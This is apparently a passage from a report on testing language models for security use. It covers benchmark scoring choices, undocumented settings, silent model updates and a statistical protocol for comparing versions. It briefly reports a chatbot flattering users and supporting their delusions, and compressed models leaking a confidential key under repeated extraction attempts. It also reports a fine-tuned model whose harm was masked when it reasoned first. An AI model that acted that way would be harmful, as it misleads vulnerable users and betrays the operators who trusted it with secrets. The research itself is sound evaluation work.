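Even with an accurate judge, the setup affects the score. The common setup ignores formatting mistakes, counts unreadable replies as wrong, gives no partial credit and uses written replies instead of option probabilities. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that each choice has a defensible alternative. They ignored formatting because none of the eight benchmarks is designed to test it. But if the hospital feeds a model's severity ratings into another program, a correct rating in the wrong place is useless, and the stricter original score may be the better guide. The researchers also switched off the providers' content filters for GPT-5.4 and Claude, so the scores don't show how often a filter would have blocked a defender's question.

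The common setup didn't favour every model, either. Claude's score on SecEval fell from 78.0% to 71.8%.

On five of the eight benchmarks, the new replies changed the model rankings more than the switch to the judge did. The researchers compared rankings using Spearman's rho, another measure of agreement, on which 1 means identical. On AthenaBench, when they marked the old and new replies with the same simple script, the two rankings had a rho of only 0.34. Replacing the script with the judge on the new replies barely changed the ranking, with a rho of 0.99. The common setup is therefore better seen as one consistent way to run the tests than as a way to find the models' true scores.

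### What to publish with a score

Readers often can't tell which settings produced a score. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left out 36 and conflicted with the released software on another eight. For example, CyberMetric's paper says models should choose words with some randomness, but the software doesn't request this. The model Primus-Merged scored 57.2% with the documented settings and 17.2% without randomness.

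The problem extends beyond these eight benchmarks. Hakim and Song could reproduce the stated matching rule for only five of 12 systems that extract facts from threat reports. When they scored the output of ten systems under eight different rules, 11 of the 45 pairs of systems changed order.

To make a score interpretable, researchers need to publish:

- the exact questions, with the source and date of the gold labels
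- the full prompt, including any solved examples and hidden instructions
- the randomness settings, the maximum length of a reply and anything that stops a reply early
- the program that extracts the answers, or the judge's version, settings and prompt
- the rules for alternative names, related answers and partly correct answers
- the number of unreadable, refused and failed replies, and whether they count as wrong
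- the method for combining the results of different tasks
- the model's exact version and the date of the test, since a provider can change the model behind a name

Evaluators should also keep the raw replies so that other researchers can apply a different marking rule without running the model again. A change to the prompt or the reply length would still require a new run. The most useful addition to Gemma-4's 100.0% score on CTI-Bench would have been the number of readable answers, which was two out of 1,000.

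## Comparing models whose versions change

A hospital that records every test setting can still get a different score next month, because the provider may have changed the model. The 2023 scores for ChatGPT and Bard, for instance, came from models that neither product uses today. When a new score is lower, the staff need to find out whether the model got worse, now answers in a different format, or scored lower by chance.

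### Four changes behind one name

"Bard" stood for three different models in 2023, and each switch replaced the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Three other parts of a product can change while the weights stay the same:

- The system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions) and tools such as web search. In 2025 users of the social network X three times got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.
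- The routing. A product may send each question to one of several models. ChatGPT has had a router since GPT-5 that decides whether a question needs a slower model that reasons first. Bard had a simpler division once Google had moved only the English version to Gemini Pro, because the language of a question could then determine which model answered it.
- The compression. Providers can store the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run but may alter its answers. Engineers call this quantization.

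A product's name can change when its model doesn't. When Google renamed Bard as Gemini, the English version had already been running on Gemini Pro for two months. Someone who compared "Bard" just before the change with "Gemini" just after it could have been testing the same model under both names.

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by using a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An undated name is usually an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months.

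They checked what nine model developers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently stood for. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. No developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so a few scores may be debatable.

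A snapshot's date also doesn't identify all the software used with the model's weights. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API doesn't have, so a defender's question about an attack might get an answer from one and a refusal from the other. Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who records the code can later confirm that they are using the same files.

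### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first well-known measurement of version drift came in July 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The final version of the paper reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, on a test of 1,000 numbers.

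The drop looked even larger in the paper's first version, from 97.6% to 2.4%. But that test used only 500 numbers, all of them prime, so always answering "prime" would have scored 100% and always answering "composite" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and only the usual guess had changed.

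The final version of the paper partly answers this objection. If half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The model's June version did hardly better, but its March version scored 84%, far too high for a model that always gave the same answer. The choice of composite numbers may explain the conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's result. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't recognise any of their composites from the last digit. A set that included even numbers would have been much easier.

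Their broader objection was that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. In the first version of the study, the March snapshot wrote 821 characters on average and the June snapshot wrote about four, which is barely enough for "No". Another task, counting "happy numbers", shows how much this mattered. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was:

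| Prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Question with the instruction to reason in steps | 83.6 | 35.2 |

Without the instruction, the June version was slightly better. Nearly all of the decline came about because the instruction didn't help it. This supports the objection but doesn't prove that the June version could still have reached 84%, because nobody found a prompt that made it do so.

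For programming, the evidence is more direct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 50 easy problems and asked for code only. The share of replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but prevent the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, but a program that ran its replies unchanged would have failed most of the time.

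Some of the other drops were just as sensitive to format. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the word. Performance also improved on some tasks. An agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia gave the exact right answer to 1.2% of questions in March and 37.8% in June, but at least some of the March failures were correct answers in a format the agent's software couldn't read. If the hospital's alert software expects "escalate" in lower case, an update that capitalises the word could break it even if the model's judgement stays the same.

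None of this supports the popular belief at the time that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse to save money. The two snapshots had different dates in their names, so users should not have expected identical answers from them. The people at risk of unexpected changes were those using the undated name. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 was declining, thought the lack of release notes was a bigger problem, since developers couldn't build dependable software on a model that changed without documentation.

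### A dated endpoint with opposite results

A change behind a dated name would be more serious, because researchers rely on such a name to keep referring to the same model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports such a change. In Liu's experiment, a DeepSeek model answered questions in one of 11 styles, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o judged each answer against another, and the program then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Zero meant no effect, and anything above 0.5 counted as strong.

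In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, with the same snapshot name and the same procedure, all eight runs gave exactly zero. Liu called a silent update by OpenAI "the only plausible explanation".

There are other explanations, and at least one is more likely. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party service called api2d, which could have passed his requests to another model or returned errors. Eight exact zeros are also odd in an experiment with so much randomness, since every win or loss should have shifted the program's preferences a little. They might mean that the program couldn't read GPT-4o's replies. In a related test, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.0, and Liu excluded that result as a data artifact. Runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers also nearly always gave zero, so the program itself may be the cause.

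On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through a different service and found the strong effect again, at 1.25 over five runs. A silent update could explain all three results only if OpenAI had changed the snapshot and then changed it back, or had served different models to the two services. A fault at api2d or in Liu's software could explain them without either. Liu didn't store the detailed preference data from May, so nobody can compare it with the June data to settle the question.

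Independent monitoring of the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, found no change between June and December 2025. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities shift slightly when someone alters the model's weights. They found 37 suspected changes, but none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. This doesn't rule out a change in 2026, and the method could miss a change that affected only the later part of a reply.

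Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. If the hospital rents such a model from a hosting company, the model can still drift because the company can change the compression or the software.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

The case for a real change is much stronger for ChatGPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. It compared 14 conversations of 20 turns each, run in early October 2025, with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August. Both tests used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest.

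In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both months' tests, so a difference in method between the two research teams is unlikely to explain the change.

However, OpenAI's documentation said that the name was an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported that the company had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and that this had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The update probably caused much of the reversal, which would mean that the model changed while its name stayed the same.

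Such updates are routine. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 behind the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's replies shorter and easier to read and removed canvas, a writing and coding tool, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A hospital employee would have seen the same model name before and after each update. The notes describe the new style but don't indicate whether the model's vulnerability ratings would change.

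Kirgis and colleagues also compared GPT-4o through the API and in the chat window on similar dates. Through the API, it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour and suggested outside help about 40 times less often. Comparing last year's API score with this year's chat score would therefore mix the effect of the version change with the effect of the product around the model.

### Unidentified models in security research

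Readers can only allow for these changes if researchers identify the exact model they tested. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine partly had the same problem. None of the 62 discussed the problem.

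To see how much a missing version can matter, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment in which "GPT-4" had looked for hateful posts on X. They tried three models that might go by that name:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The two newer models applied a stricter definition of hate. GPT-4.1 classed one crude insult against unvaccinated people as toxic but not hateful, because it didn't incite violence. A prompt that defined hate more precisely might have reduced the gap somewhat.

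These models differ more than the word "snapshot" suggests, since GPT-4.1 is a separate model and Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in the paper. But if a paper says only "GPT-4", readers have to guess which one it tested. The effect was measured on hate speech and could be quite different for cyber-defence alerts. But if a model's threshold for calling an alert an attack moved by as much, the model would go from missing 18 attacks in 100 to missing 59, and its higher precision might make analysts think it had improved.

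For compression, Evertz and colleagues measured resistance to attack, not precision and recall. They gave each model a secret key with orders to keep it confidential, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The share of attempts that succeeded, in percent, depended on how many bits stored each weight:

| Model and source of the compressed copy | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
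| Code Llama 7B, Ollama | 69.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Code Llama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

Heavy compression made Code Llama and Llama 3.1 leak more, but Llama 2 from Ollama leaked less. The two 8-bit copies of Code Llama are the most worrying for anyone trying to reproduce a result, because one leaked the key more than four times as often as the other despite having the same name and number of bits. If the hospital keeps a small model on its own computers as a fallback, it should record exactly which file it downloaded and which software runs the model.

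### Old and new versions on 200 questions

Suppose the hospital has 200 fixed questions about its own systems. The old version of its model answers 160 correctly (80%) and the new version answers 150 (75%). Because both versions answered the same questions, the staff can compare them one question at a time:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 135 | 25 | 160 |
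| Old version wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The new version lost 25 correct answers and gained 15. McNemar's test uses only these 40 questions, because the other 160 give no information about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 40 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5

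To be significant at the usual 5% level, the statistic would have to exceed 3.84. A value of 2.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.11, and an exact calculation with 40 coin tosses gives 0.15, so two equally good versions would fairly often produce a split this uneven. A split of 27 losses and 13 gains would have been significant.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

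Margin = 1.96 × √[(lost + gained) − (lost − gained)² / n] / n

Margin = 1.96 × √(40 − 100/200) / 200 ≈ 0.062

The new version could therefore be anywhere from about 11 percentage points worse to 1 point better. Kaplan (2026) recommends stating such limits whenever a test finds no change, so that readers know how large a change the test could have missed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). If the proportions of losses and gains stayed the same, the hospital would need about 625 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

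A new version of a model can give different answers without giving worse ones. Some answers would change even if the old version were run twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this on 1,506 opinion questions. Between repeat runs, the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June snapshot to 7.0%, while answers from the two snapshots differed on 27%.

At the higher rate of 7%, the hospital would expect 200 × 0.07 = 14 changed answers from an unchanged model, but it found at least 40. If each question had an independent 7% chance of changing, the standard deviation would be √(200 × 0.07 × 0.93), or 3.6. Chance alone would almost never produce 40 changes, which is about seven standard deviations above the expected number.

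The real gap is probably larger, because the 40 includes only answers that went from right to wrong or the reverse, and leaves out any wrong answer replaced by a different wrong one. But the 7% comes from an old model answering opinion questions, so the hospital's own rate could be higher or lower. To measure it, the hospital should run the old version twice and count the disagreements, which Kaplan calls a null test.

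The staff have strong evidence that the model has changed but weak evidence that it has become worse. They should read the 25 lost questions before deciding. If most of them concern small details of network addresses, the update may be harmless. If most are attacks that the new version labels harmless, the hospital has a reason to delay the update and write more questions of that kind, even though the overall difference isn't significant.

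GPT-4 showed the same pattern on a US medical licensing exam. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, with 4.0% going from wrong to right. A hospital that compared only the two averages would have underestimated how many answers it could no longer rely on.

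### A protocol for updates

The hospital can run these comparisons routinely. It needs a few hundred good questions, some storage and someone with the authority to postpone an update.

1. Use dated snapshots wherever the provider offers them, and record the service that ran the model and its tools along with the other settings that affect a score. For a downloaded model, record the compression and keep a copy of the file.
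2. Write a private set of questions from the hospital's own incidents and systems. With a public set, contamination could make the newer version look like an improvement. Sending questions to an outside provider also discloses them, so the hospital should check how the provider may use them and add new ones regularly.
3. Store every complete reply, including refusals and error messages.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same day, through the same service, with the same prompts and marking rules. Run the old version twice to measure its disagreement with itself. If Liu had been able to run both versions side by side, a fault at api2d would probably have affected both.
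5. Compare the versions question by question, and set limits in advance for the errors that matter most.
6. Repeat the test after every announced update, and at regular intervals in case there was an unannounced one.

*RADE*, a framework for deploying models safely, suggests two sets of questions for each update. *RADE* (2026) combines a fixed set, which shows what has changed, with a fresh one that reflects new conditions. For models that choose between actions, it proposes a simple measure of drift:

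D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different actions

If the two versions disagree on whether to escalate 12 of 200 alerts, D is 0.06. The new version may be right in all 12 cases, but staff can use the disagreements to identify which alerts to read. D doesn't capture changes that leave the action the same, such as when the new version still escalates an alert correctly but gives a wrong explanation.

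For the limits in step 5, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends an automatic gate that blocks any update that fails a set standard until someone has reviewed it. The hospital might block any version that misses more known attacks than the old one. This works only if the hospital can choose when to switch. With an alias or the ordinary chat window, the new version is already in use when testing begins.

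Tests should also use the settings that staff use. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice, even with up to three quarters of the advice harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A hospital that tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could miss such a change. Kaplan deliberately altered small models, so an ordinary update may have a much smaller effect.

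The one-letter method of Chauvin and colleagues can flag a possible change in a model between full tests. They estimate that hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year. The method requires the provider to return token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did. It also can't show whether the answers got better or worse, so the hospital would still have to run its questions.

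Provider contracts can hinder independent testing. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that banned benchmarking or could plausibly be read as banning it. Most of these clauses are probably not aimed at a hospital that tests a model for its own use, but the hospital should check the terms before publishing its results.

### After a model is withdrawn

The protocol requires access to the old version, which providers eventually switch off. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The shutdown date can also depend on the seller. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A hospital that needs more time for a comparison may find the old model at another company, though perhaps with different filters or software around it.

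Stored replies remain useful after a model is withdrawn. Researchers can mark them again, or put the same questions to a new model and compare the two models' results with McNemar's test. But they can't ask the old model anything new. If they have only one reply per question, they can't measure how often its answers to the same question varied. They also can't find out whether a clearer prompt would have fixed its mistakes, whether renaming a function would have caused an error, or how it would have investigated an alert with a better search tool.

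The 2023 test of security myths included no true claims. Anyone can now write some and test Gemini on them, but the early version of Bard, which ran on LaMDA, is no longer available. Models with public weights don't have this problem, because anyone who kept the files and the software can still run them.
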